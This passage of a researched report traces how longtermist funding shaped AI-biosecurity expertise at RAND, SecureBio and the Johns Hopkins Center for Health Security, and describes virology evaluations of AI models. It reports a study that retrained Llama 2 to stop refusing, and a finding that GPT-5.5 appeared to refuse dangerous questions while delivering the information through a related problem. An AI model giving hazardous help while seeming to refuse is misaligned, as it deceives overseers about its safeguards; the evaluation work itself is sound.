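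Some of Cruz's other claims are less reliable. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. He also wrote in September 2024 that Matheny was a member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, though VentureBeat had reported that Matheny's term would end in December 2023. Matheny still had a conflict of interest, because he served on the trust while RAND, which he led, was advising on rules for AI companies. He also sat on the board of the Horizon Institute, which placed AI fellows in government.

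Nevo defended RAND to VentureBeat. He found Politico's tone conspiratorial and said that giving research to policymakers "is literally what we do". He said that he and the Meselson Center had not worked directly on the order, though their research might have influenced parts of it indirectly. He also thought links to effective altruism were unsurprising, because the movement had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and anyone with long experience in the field had probably met its members.

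Nevo had written on an effective altruist website that he was "excited about almost anything EA-related", so his own link to the movement went well beyond meeting people. His explanation also works better for AI than for biology. Governments, universities and older institutes had employed biosecurity specialists for decades, so the White House could have found plenty of advisers on biological weapons with no connection to the movement. If it relied mainly on RAND, it chose advisers who were unusually likely to connect biological risk with advanced AI.

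The order also came three months before RAND published its null result, so RAND staff were recommending safeguards before their colleagues had published RAND's best evidence on how much the models helped. This does not make the testing rule a mistake, since the point of testing is to find out whether a model is dangerous.

### Records published in 2026

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published documents about Matheny's earlier time at the White House, where he had hired Benjamin Buchanan, a former colleague from CSET, to help with AI policy. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, and the federal government repaid the university each month. Taxpayers ultimately covered the cost, whereas Open Philanthropy had paid for the fellowships in Congress.

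Buchanan became important to the administration's limits on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had been an early investor, later urged President Trump to keep such controls. Critics saw a conflict of interest. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The newspaper noted that donors often support people who already agree with them, so a shared funder does not prove that anyone took instructions.

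The documents strengthen the evidence that Matheny recruited from a network he had helped to build. They add little about biosecurity, because Buchanan had directed a project on AI and cybersecurity and the policy was about chips.

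## SecureBio and the biologists it hired

Seth Donoughe, one of the biologists who moved to RAND, came from SecureBio, an American non-profit that works on pandemics and AI. One of its two divisions looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. The other tests AI models' knowledge of biology and their ability to apply it. SecureBio has taken millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, and some of its staff came to it through effective altruism. Donoughe had spent his career in evolutionary and cell biology.

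### From gene drives to pandemics

Kevin Esvelt, SecureBio's co-founder, first became known for his work in genetics. According to MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt Granted Tenure*, he earned a doctorate in biochemistry at Harvard and then worked there with George Church on CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. In 2013 he pioneered using CRISPR to make a gene drive. An animal normally passes each copy of a gene to about half its offspring, but a gene drive copies itself so that nearly all of them inherit it. A change made in a few animals could therefore eventually spread through a whole wild population.

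Esvelt found a way for one laboratory to alter a species, so he has good reason to think about misuse, whatever he believes about the far future. At the MIT Media Lab, he later developed "daisy drives", which limit how far a genetic change can spread. He also leads a project on Nantucket to engineer mice immune to Lyme disease, and the local community has a say in it.

Open Philanthropy began paying for Esvelt's research in 2019. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that someone in the funder's biosecurity group had suggested looking into mirror life, and that Esvelt's funded research included it. The funder therefore probably had some influence on what he studied.

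According to Open Philanthropy, the first grant covered catastrophic risks, global health and animal welfare. All three were already priorities for effective altruists. Open Philanthropy made the second grant for biosecurity alone, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie investigated it. The table adds the later grants, including those listed in Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* (2024) and *Stanford University Biosecurity Workshop*.

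| Recipient | Purpose | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Media Lab | Esvelt's research on catastrophic risks, global health and animal welfare | March 2019 | $1,000,000 |
| MIT Media Lab | Esvelt's biosecurity research | March 2021 | $1,000,000 |
| MIT Media Lab | Biosecurity research, mainly early detection | After March 2021 | $2,648,881 |
| MIT Media Lab | Gift to Esvelt's research group | Not given | $264,000 |
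| SecureBio | Research on risks from advanced biotechnology | By November 2023 | $1,420,937 |
| SecureBio | Jeff Kaufman's early-warning project | Not given | $570,000 |
| SecureBio | Nucleic Acid Observatory, a pathogen-detection programme | Not given | $3,430,000 |
| SecureBio | General support | November 2024 | $4,000,000 |
| SecureBio | Measuring how groups of experts do on a virology test | March 2025 | $37,000 |
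| SecureBio | Online dashboard of AI models' biology scores | Not given | $18,550 |

The MIT grants come to about $4.9 million and the SecureBio grants to about $9.5 million. An older Open Philanthropy page lists only $340,000 for Kaufman's project, so the funder presumably added to it later. Only the last two grants, $55,550 in all, were specifically for AI testing. That is less than 1 per cent of SecureBio's total, though SecureBio could also spend its general support on AI.

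SecureBio took up the problem that Esvelt was already studying at MIT. Open Philanthropy noted that the third MIT grant was mainly for early detection, and SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory does the same kind of work. SecureBio's founding plan also came from Esvelt. His white paper *Delay, Detect, Defend*, which SecureBio lists on its website, discusses how to prepare for a future in which thousands of people could release new pandemics.

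Esvelt trained and worked at universities and had no longtermist employer before SecureBio. But Open Philanthropy had funded him for four years before he published on the dangers of language models, so he was a community insider by definition. His tie was stronger than one short grant would create, because the funder renewed its support and then paid for the organisation he co-founded. He was already an established geneticist when the funding began. Longtermist money helped him do more biosecurity research, and AI then became relevant to his question about how many people could start a pandemic.

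### The 2023 experiments and their critics

Esvelt and his colleagues ran two experiments on language models in 2023. In one, for *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Esvelt and colleagues had three groups of students without graduate training in science ask chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four potential pandemic viruses and suggested how someone might obtain them.

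Gopal, Esvelt and colleagues ran the second experiment to test whether publishing the weights of future models could help people obtain pandemic viruses. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The participants had studied biology at college or graduate level. They questioned an ordinary version of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, and a version modified to stop refusing. They could also search the web. They found several, but not all, of the steps needed to obtain the 1918 influenza virus.

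Neither experiment had a comparison group that used only the internet. This was a central complaint in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay by the pseudonymous critic 1a3orn, who followed every citation about biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly.

1a3orn wanted evidence that language models offer information people cannot easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. To illustrate the second point, 1a3orn compared biological weapons with atomic bombs, where the main obstacle is probably getting refined uranium, so censoring physics textbooks would do little good.

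The citations did not establish either claim. Some were background material, and others were statements from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had not published the data behind its conclusions. Only two looked like independent research: Sandbrink's 2023 paper on AI and biological misuse, and the experiment with students. But Sandbrink's paper cited the experiment, as did publications from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Helena, a think tank. A reader could easily have mistaken one weak experiment for several separate findings.

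The essay then listed Open Philanthropy's grants of about $1.4 million to SecureBio, $77,000 to Sandbrink, half a million dollars to Helena, at least $4 million to the Center for AI Safety and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. 1a3orn offered two explanations. The funder may have sincerely wanted to know whether open models were dangerous, and the researchers may have left out the necessary control groups by mistake. Or the funder may have wanted papers that policy writers could cite in support of a ban.

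SecureBio staff accepted much of the scientific criticism. One co-author of the second paper agreed that a group using only Google would have made the experiment more rigorous, and said the team had discussed including one and decided against it. The co-author also agreed that the paper did not show that existing open models made bioterrorism by non-experts significantly more likely, but still expected future models to do so because they would work like cheap expert tutors.

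Another SecureBio employee gave a different defence in the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, arguing that biosecurity researchers often have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish, so their public papers may not contain their real reasons for concern. The employee admitted that someone who had misread a secret example would still be wrong. 1a3orn replied that an organisation asking for laws on the basis of secret evidence should be beyond reproach in everything it does publish, and should pay critics to work with it.

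Other readers thought the essay misrepresented the policy paper, which asked developers to assess each model's risks and said in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were too risky. A researcher at another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy could recall only one occasion in a year and a half when the funder had asked for specific work. This testimony is useful but covers only one organisation, and the suggestion about mirror life shows that the funder's staff did sometimes propose subjects.

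1a3orn cited a paper by a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, another of the funder's grantees, for the view that knowledge is not the main obstacle to a biological weapon. RAND published its null result two months after the essay appeared. Both cases count against the idea that the funder's money could only produce alarming results. The two SecureBio experiments were still flawed, because they could not have shown whether chatbots were more useful than a search engine.

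Some effective altruists took the accusation seriously. One commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a post about the essay on the movement's forum, argued that the claim about the funder mattered more to the forum's readers than the claim about the science, and that they should not stay silent about it.

### A programmer, a virologist and a cell biologist

Jeff Kaufman worked as a programmer for fourteen years, mostly on advertising and web performance, and spent about a decade at Google. His *My Mid-Career Transition into Biosecurity* describes "earning to give", an effective altruist practice of taking well-paid work in order to donate. His last formal biology course was in ninth grade, at about age 14.

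He moved to the Nucleic Acid Observatory in 2022 because he thought organisations would probably rather have his time than his money. He thought the observatory had good people but was too academic and had too little experience of building things quickly. When asked why he had not chosen AI, he said that some biology was also very computational, that he wanted to work with people in person in Boston, and that he thought effective altruists were putting too much into AI compared with biosecurity.

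Kaufman is a community insider, but unlike the people this history set out to trace, he chose biosecurity over AI. He works on detecting outbreaks. He brought programming and management skills and learned the biology on the job, an approach he warned only works when enough of his colleagues have scientific training. An organisation staffed entirely by people like him could process the data from a wastewater sample but would not know which virus to worry about.

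In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Donoughe calls Jasper Götting a virologist with deep biosecurity experience. In the second half of the post, Ben Mueller of SecureBio says that Götting started in the laboratory, then worked on equipment for preventing pandemics, and joined SecureBio in spring 2024 to help lead a new virology test for AI. Götting later became head of AI research, and in 2026 he succeeded Donoughe as director of the AI division.

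Götting kept working on pandemic prevention, and AI became part of it as the danger changed. Whether he was also an insider before 2024 depends on who employed him or paid for the equipment work, which Mueller does not say. A virologist can do that work at a university, a company or a longtermist non-profit, and where Götting did it would affect whether he counts as an insider, but not what he knew about viruses.

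Donoughe is the best example of an outsider. He had studied evolutionary and cell biology for sixteen years and was a postdoctoral researcher in Chicago when someone introduced him to Mueller in February 2024. His research used new tools and computational models to study how cells signal, form tissues and evolve. Nothing in either man's account suggests that Donoughe had previously held a longtermist post or grant, or worked on AI risk or biosecurity.

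SecureBio wanted someone who could measure AI models carefully, and Mueller says he decided after a few meetings that Donoughe should lead the programme. Donoughe then hired biologists and engineers, some with similarly unexpected backgrounds. Jon Sanders, for example, had built equipment for deep-ocean sampling and studied the microbes that live in unusual animals. A longtermist-funded organisation can therefore bring in people who know little about longtermism if it needs a skill its own community lacks.

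Donoughe spent two years as an insider at SecureBio and probably adopted some of its assumptions. In his farewell post, he argues that tacit knowledge matters less than many people think. He reports that SecureBio's studies found that scientists tend to overestimate their own abilities, how much they agree with one another and how hard it is to put their knowledge into words. He is credible on this point because he has sixteen years of experience as a bench scientist and the claim diminishes his own profession. But he bases it on research he directed at SecureBio, so it is hard to count it as an outsider's independent opinion.

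Donoughe left for RAND in 2026 to work on emergency preparedness, but he remains a senior adviser to SecureBio. Both organisations have Open Philanthropy funding, so the new expertise he brought into the network stayed there when he changed jobs.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The AI division's first large project was the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety. It measures how well a model can work out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment or how to fix it. Virologists with doctorates wrote and checked its 322 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives the number of experts involved as 57. The virologists tried to write questions that a web search could not answer, and many questions included images from the laboratory.

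SecureBio and its partner published the test in April 2025. Human experts averaged 22.1 per cent, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that the experts had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities. On question sets matched to each person's field, o3 outscored 94 per cent of the virologists.

The virologists' score of 22 per cent does not measure how well they do their normal work, because the question writers deliberately chose problems that call for rare knowledge, and a working scientist can ask a colleague. Open Philanthropy paid for a fairer comparison, in which experts answered the questions as a group. Its *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records that grant under AI risk, unlike SecureBio's larger grants for biosecurity.

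The test dealt with part of 1a3orn's objection. The experts could search the web and still did worse than o3, so the model was providing help that search did not easily replace, at least for these questions. The test could not show that such help removes the main obstacle to an attack, because someone with a correct answer still needs materials, equipment and the skill to use them.

The test's creators recommended keeping the most dangerous virology abilities out of public models and giving approved researchers separate access. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added safeguards to its models in response, according to the Center for AI Safety. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the test had become one of the three public biology tests that AI companies use most often.

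Models have improved rapidly. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the test's text-only questions rose more than fourfold over that period. In April 2026, SecureBio found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded every expert score on its knowledge tests. GPT-5.6 Sol then set new highs on three of four such tests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

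Developers were still using the virology test in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model with an expert score of 21.1 per cent on the text-only part. It counts 279 questions in the full test, but 172 need images, so the comparison covers only 107. The total may be lower than 322 because SecureBio keeps some questions private to check whether models have seen the others before. The report notes that the test measures virology knowledge and does not show whether a model could help someone through an entire attack.

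SecureBio has since built harder tests, and in 2026 Mueller said a second version of the virology test would follow soon. The expert scores below are the ones he and the Center for AI Safety report.

| Test | What the AI has to do | Average expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solve problems in virology experiments | 22.1% |
| World Class Biology | Solve unusually hard problems that need rare expertise | Under 15% |
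| ABC-Bench | Carry out technical steps towards assembling viral DNA | 24% |
| ABLE | Plan and run work that uses specialised biological AI tools | Not given |

ABC-Bench and ABLE test AI agents on tasks, while the other two test models' knowledge. On ABC-Bench, leading models matched or beat biologists with doctorates. SecureBio ran one AI-written procedure on a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. This is stronger evidence of practical ability than a written answer, but the test covered only one step and used equipment that few amateurs have.

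Donoughe thinks this way of testing will eventually stop working. If models outperform every available expert, nobody can write a reliable answer key. SecureBio is therefore trying questions whose answers come from new experiments. For example, a model might predict how a cell will respond to a change, and researchers would then make the change to check the prediction. Donoughe admits that this won't work for judging a new theory or research direction, whose value may take years to become clear. He also wants more studies of scientists working with AI, because a model's score alone may be a poor guide to what a scientist and the model can do together.

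### Money from AI companies

Mueller says the AI division began because leading AI companies wanted help understanding what their models could do in biology. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that those companies set up, supported the virology test. Longtermist funders had helped create an organisation with suitable biologists, but much of the demand for its AI work came from the companies.

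SecureBio now evaluates models for the companies that make them. Under its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, it asks companies to cover the cost of some tests and takes no money for others, and it promises to disclose which arrangement applied. Payment can never depend on the result. Companies see a report before publication and may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove an unfavourable finding. They may not train their models on the questions.

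These rules deal well with a company that openly tries to buy a good result, but less well with an evaluator who gradually becomes more lenient in the hope of another contract. People inside SecureBio think the second problem is more likely. Donations from Anthropic employees raise a similar concern, because SecureBio also tests Anthropic's models.

The assessment of GPT-5.5 was a somewhat difficult case for the rules, because OpenAI paid SecureBio's costs while the OpenAI Foundation was considering a large grant to SecureBio's detection division. The foundation owns about a quarter of the OpenAI company, and the two have almost identical boards. SecureBio still published a serious criticism while the grant was pending. It reported that on several tests, the model appeared to refuse a dangerous question but then gave the requested information by solving a closely related problem.

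The foundation later awarded $17.2 million, about 1.8 times the combined Open Philanthropy grants to SecureBio listed above. It gave the money to the detection division, which has separate leadership and budgets from the AI division, and gained no formal control over what SecureBio publishes about AI models. The published criticism is good evidence that the evaluators resisted pressure on that occasion, but a single case cannot show whether they always would, especially now that they know how much the foundation is willing to give.

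SecureBio also depends on companies for access. It can test an unreleased model only if the developer shares it, preferably in a version without safety filters, so that evaluators can see what information the model could provide if its safeguards failed. SecureBio promises to say publicly when a company has not given it enough access. A company that disliked its reports could still choose a different evaluator for the next model.

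## Established health-security experts who took up AI

D.A. Henderson, who had led the World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox, founded the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 1998, eighteen years before it received its first grant from Open Philanthropy. According to the Center's *Our History*, it was the first non-governmental organisation to study how vulnerable American civilians were to biological weapons. Its senior staff were already well known in biosecurity before longtermist donors took an interest, which makes it a useful comparison with SecureBio and the Oxford institute.

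### From smallpox exercises to AI models

In 2005 the centre ran Atlantic Storm, an exercise in which former senior officials played heads of state during a smallpox attack by terrorists. In 2015 Tom Inglesby, now the centre's director, wrote with David Relman of Stanford about the risk of bioterrorism and about pathogens that could cause pandemics.

Inglesby worked in government for part of the COVID-19 pandemic, first as an adviser to the health department and then as White House testing coordinator, according to WHO's *Dr Thomas V. Inglesby*. The earliest item in the centre's dated list of its AI work, *AIxBio*, is his November 2023 testimony on AI in health care. By June 2026 the list held 25 policy documents and publications. Interviewed for The Cipher Brief's *Assessing the Dangers of AI and Biosecurity*, he called on the United States and other countries to build guardrails against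 AI that makes dangerous viruses easier to recreate.

Anita Cicero, for years deputy director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, is a lawyer. She greatly expanded the centre's work on epidemic preparedness and global catastrophic biological risks, according to its *Anita Cicero, JD*. WHO's *Anita Cicero* also lists the governance of dual-use research among her areas of work. In February 2025 she was on the programme of a Paris conference session about safety and security when scientists use AI in biology.

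That May, Inglesby and Cicero published *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* with Pannu, Bloomfield and four other colleagues. The paper shows how Inglesby and Cicero moved from health security to AI. The group argued that AI companies had no common way to test biological models for danger, while biologists had spent decades deciding which experiments needed special oversight. They matched each existing category of worrying experiment with an AI capability. Of their examples, scientists had fully demonstrated only one, the design of viral variants that escape immunity.

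They also applied a lesson from laboratory regulation. Governments have often controlled pathogens by listing them, but a list can't include an organism that nobody has made yet. Pannu and colleagues therefore wanted testers to examine what a model enables someone to do, such as make a virus more transmissible, and to start with abilities that could lead to a pandemic.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) is a later proposal that goes further into machine learning. It noted that the developers of a genetic model called Evo 2 had left viruses that infect humans and related organisms out of its training data, and that the model did badly on tasks involving human viruses. It improved when some of the team trained it further on the missing data. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that controlling a small amount of new data might limit what models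 can do. They proposed sorting biological data into five levels, with no restrictions on the great majority. Researchers could work on the most sensitive data only inside a secure computing system. The team admitted that the scheme would need revising if models learned enough from ordinary sequence data. Its members came from RAND, Oxford, Stanford and Fordham as well as the Hopkins centre.

This fits the explanation that AI entered a subject these people already studied. The centre's position was also fairly restrained. Its 2025 briefing, *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, called the present risks low but likely to rise and asked Congress for narrow legislation aimed at mass-casualty events.

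### What $53 million bought

Open Philanthropy has given the centre more than it gave RAND or SecureBio.

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Fellowship for emerging leaders, three years | $2,744,000 |
| January 2017 | General support and work on catastrophic risks, three years | $16,000,000 |
| June 2018 | Fellowship and panel at a synthetic biology conference | $127,600 |
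| September 2019 | Policy research, catastrophic risks and the fellowship, three years | $20,192,755 |
| After February 2020 | Doctoral programme, three years | $3,908,161 |
| May 2023 | Early-career scholars | $381,220 |
| 2023 | Biosecurity and catastrophic pandemics, three years | $10,000,000 |
| 2024 | Early-career scholars | $86,981 |

These awards total about $53.4 million, not counting an earlier grant for the doctoral programme. Longterm Wiki's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, an entry in a database of grants, records the 2018 award. The other figures come from the funder's notices, and the smallest is from Open Philanthropy's *John Hopkins Center for Health Security*.

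The 2017 grant mattered most because it changed who paid for the centre. Open Philanthropy expected the annual budget to rise from $5.3 million to about $8 million (*Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, 2017). It would provide $5.3 million a year, or two-thirds of the new budget. The budget grew by only about half the grant's annual amount because some of the grant replaced money from the centre's previous host, and some paid for staff to leave projects they thought less important.

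Open Philanthropy argued that its funding would make the centre more independent, since the centre had relied heavily on government contracts and could now speak more candidly. That is plausible where the government is concerned, but a centre that gets two-thirds of its money from one foundation has a new reason for caution. Open Philanthropy also noted that the centre gave catastrophic risks a lower priority than it did. The two agreed that about a third of the centre's money and staff time would go to such risks, and Open Philanthropy planned to give feedback on which projects to prioritise. NonProfit PRO's *JHU Center for Health Security Receives $16M Grant from Open Philanthropy Project* reported that the work would include how new technologies could reduce or increase biological risks. Inglesby testified on AI almost seven years later.

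Longtermist funding makes Inglesby and Cicero insiders by definition, since the centre took such grants long before either of them worked on AI. In practice, the label is much less informative about them than about Cassidy Nelson, who built her biosecurity career at longtermist-funded institutions. Inglesby was writing about pandemic pathogens and terrorism before the first grant. The grants did not introduce the centre to the subject, though they probably moved it towards the worst cases and gave its staff time to think about them.

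The centre seems to have taken up AI largely in response to government. Nine of the 13 policy documents on its AI list respond to a federal agency or commission that had asked for comments or published proposals. An established health-security centre would probably have answered many of those requests regardless of who funded it, though perhaps fewer than this one did.

The funder also supported other parts of the American biosecurity establishment. It gave $1.2 million to a global health security centre at Georgetown University in 2020, according to Longterm Wiki's *Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security*, and $4.6 million to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense* (2026). If any grant made its recipient an insider, few independent American biosecurity groups would count as outsiders.

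### The fellowship that trained the funders

Influence also ran the other way. In 2012 the centre launched the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship, a part-time programme of workshops and introductions lasting about ten months. The Department of Defense paid for the first five years, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when the fellowship looked unlikely to continue. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* acknowledges that it did so partly on the advice of its programme officer, Jaime Yassif, who had been in the fellowship's first class.

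Andrew Snyder-Beattie was a fellow at the centre in 2018. According to Open Philanthropy, in September 2019 he investigated the $20.2 million grant to the centre, which also funded the fellowship. A biosecurity grantmaker would have had to consider the centre anyway, since his employer already regarded it as the leading American biosecurity think tank. Still, he was assessing an organisation that had selected him as a fellow a year earlier.

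Many people from the earlier cases appear in the class lists of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship: Gregory Lewis in 2019, Nelson and Chris Bakerlee in 2021, Jonas Sandbrink in 2022, Sophie Rose in 2023, Richard Moulange in 2025 and Jasper Götting in 2026. Most of them already had a longtermist employer or funder when they joined. The fellowship introduced them to people from the army, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and foreign health ministries, but it did not make them longtermists or biosecurity specialists.

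The fellowship classes have changed as longtermist biosecurity has grown. Snyder-Beattie seems to have been the only one of the 28 fellows in 2018 who worked at a longtermist institute. At least four of the 25 fellows in 2026 came from organisations concerned with existential risk or built with longtermist money: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, SecureBio, GovAI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. More than 270 people applied for that class. Most of the other fellows worked for governments, universities, companies or international bodies, so the programme is still one of the places where the two communities meet.

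### Gryphon Scientific and the National Academies

Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that worked with RAND on its 2024 trial, had weaker ties to longtermist funding. Its founder, Rocco Casagrande, is a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. In spring 2023 he took a box of test tubes to the White House to show officials what a chatbot had told him about starting a pandemic, according to *How to solve AI biosecurity* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Longtermist specialists were publishing their first papers on AI at about the same time.

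Gryphon sold research to clients, including AI companies, rather than relying on a standing foundation grant. Donors helped fund RAND's trial, so some philanthropic money may have reached Gryphon indirectly. Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, bought Gryphon in April 2024.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* compares four early studies of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. Gryphon took part in three of them, which is also a problem, though one unrelated to effective altruism.

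| Study | Participants | Comparison with the internet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students at MIT | 9–12 | No | Chatbots might help |
| RAND, with Gryphon | 45 | Yes | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, with Gryphon | 100 | Yes | No significant difference |
| Anthropic's Claude 3, with Gryphon | Not given | Yes | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

All three studies with a comparison group therefore involved the same outside firm, Gryphon. Most of the results were reassuring, but if Gryphon misjudged which steps in an attack are hard, all three studies could share the error. A shared contractor can make results less independent, just as a shared funder can.

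The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the American government, are further still from the longtermist network. The Department of Defense commissioned their March 2025 report on AI in the life sciences under the same executive order that RAND staff had helped to draft. According to a summary by Sundaram, a researcher at Cambridge's existential-risk centre, the committee found that AI tools could already help design toxins and other single molecules, or soon would. The tools could not modify a known pathogen to make it more harmful or design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no datasets that could train a model to do so.

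Although the committee was careful, its second finding soon went out of date. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* reports that scientists have since used AI to design and make a virus not found in nature. This does not show that AI can design a virus that spreads among people.

Even this committee included someone from the Hopkins centre, the immunologist and senior scholar Gigi Gronvall, according to CSPO's *Gigi Gronvall*. One member from a longtermist-funded centre does not compromise a Pentagon-funded report, and a committee that excluded everyone with such a link would have lost a good deal of expertise.

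Former officials have taken up AI as well. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026), who once held that post, argues that governments should agree in advance on what would trigger action and should not rely on companies' voluntary safeguards. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) includes AI models in a much wider plan. Most of its chapters cover detecting outbreaks, working out who caused them, and keeping hospitals and supply chains running.

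### Who signed the 2025 statement

In July 2025 forty people signed the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative organised through its AIxBio Global Forum. They warned that AI could help more people cause harm with biology and could make the worst possible harm greater, perhaps within a few years. Sigrid Bratlie, Santanu Dasgupta and Yi Zeng signed later, bringing the total to 43. Nelson and Sandbrink both signed.

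The table sorts all 43 by the institution they listed, with the rules applied from top to bottom. A grant to another part of a large university does not count.

| Group | Rule | Signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist-founded | Set up since 2015 to reduce catastrophic or extreme risks, with known longtermist funding | Hendrycks, Nelson, Swett | 3 |
| Older but longtermist-funded | Older than that, with known longtermist funding for the organisation or, at a university, the signatory's own group | Esvelt, Inglesby, Severance, Yassif | 4 |
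| Neither | A university, public body, established company or government-backed international body, with no such funding known | Berman, Cameron, Church, Cong, Diggans, Guerra, Hebbeler, Lee, Namdeo, Okolo, Relman, Tomori, Wang, Wheeler, Yao, Zeng, Zhang | 17 |
| Unclear | Everyone else, including people at small non-profits and consultancies, and people who listed several kinds of institution or none | Bengio, Bobadoye, Bratlie, Campos, Carter, Clark, Dasgupta, Espona, Gopal, Hamilton, Isaac, Mackelprang, Millett, Qureshi, Ramakrishnan, Sandbrink, Teran, Tse, Yusuf | 19 |

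Anjali Gopal listed Anthropic, an established company, but Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in it, so it would be overconfident to place Gopal under "neither".

Seven of the 43, or 16 per cent, listed an institution with known longtermist backing. If all the unclear cases had it too, the figure would be 26, or 60 per cent. The true share is probably somewhere in between, since several of the unclear organisations work on AI safety, where longtermist money is common, while others are consultancies that may never have applied for any.

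Sorting people by institution also leaves out their past affiliations. Piers Millett and Sandbrink count as unclear, although both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Moving them out of that category raises the known share to nine of 43, or 21 per cent. Claire Qureshi listed Sentinel Bio, which advises donors on biosecurity grants, but a year earlier her Hopkins fellowship entry read "Helena / Effective Giving". At least 11 of the signatories have completed that fellowship, and the table puts three of them, Steph Guerra, Judith Okolo and Nicole Wheeler, under "neither". People with no longtermist employer may still know the network well.

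The signatories come from at least nine countries: Britain, Canada, China, India, New Zealand, Nigeria, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Much of this range comes from the "neither" group, in which nine of the 17 people work at institutions in Asia, Africa or Britain. All seven people with known longtermist backing work in the United States or Britain. This difference may partly reflect gaps in the records, because the best-documented longtermist grants went to American and British organisations.

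These percentages don't describe biosecurity specialists in general. People signed because they agreed with the text, so anyone who thought the danger exaggerated had good reason not to sign. They also had to hear about it, which was easier for people NTI already knew, and two of the signatories worked there. The forum wanted international members, which could have lowered the longtermist share. Not all the signatories are biologists. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao are computer scientists, and Helen Clark is a former prime minister.

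### Specialists who doubted the focus on AI

Biosecurity experts already disagreed considerably in 2015, when the Hopkins centre asked them how likely a bioterrorist attack was and which kinds were most likely. They later disagreed about AI too. In January 2024 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created, concluded that language models did not yet significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon, because they offered only what people could already find online.

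Two researchers quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, from early 2026, doubted that AI was the best place to intervene. David Manheim said that "the vast majority" of what would reduce biological risk had nothing to do with AI. Steph Batalis agreed, because basic defences such as compulsory screening of DNA orders were still missing. Longtermist ties evidently did not determine people's views on AI any more than training in biosecurity did. Manheim founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, and Batalis works at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy largely funded in its early years. Sundaram, who warns against treating AI as if it had "near-magical qualities", works at a centre for existential risk.

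AI researchers and biosecurity practitioners disagree partly because they start from different questions. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* examines why attacks are so rare, and observes that AI researchers tend to study how AI could help someone build a weapon, while biosecurity practitioners look for what currently prevents it. Most people who want to cause harm choose bombs or guns, which are easier to control than a virus. Batalis pointed out that many people already have the skills. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare.

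This is a good argument against assuming that skill is the only barrier, but it does not show that spreading the skill would be safe. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* cites an estimate that about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. To use an invented figure, suppose that one person in a million wants to start a pandemic, and that skilled people are as likely to want it as anyone else. The expected number of people with both the wish and the ability is then 0.03, so decades without an attack would be no surprise. If AI raised the number of capable people to 3 million, the expected number would be three. Both sides can therefore accept the same history and disagree about the future.

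Laboratory trials can partly answer whether AI can enlarge the capable group that much. Transformer describes one by the non-profit Active Site, in which 153 novices attempted five biology tasks with either a language model or the internet alone. Only 5 to 7 per cent of either group finished the three core tasks, the model made no significant difference, and participants often named YouTube as their most useful source. The British AI Security Institute had found that models greatly helped people write plans, but carrying out a plan also takes manual skill. Active Site tested models from mid-2025, so its result is weak evidence about those on sale at the end of 2026.

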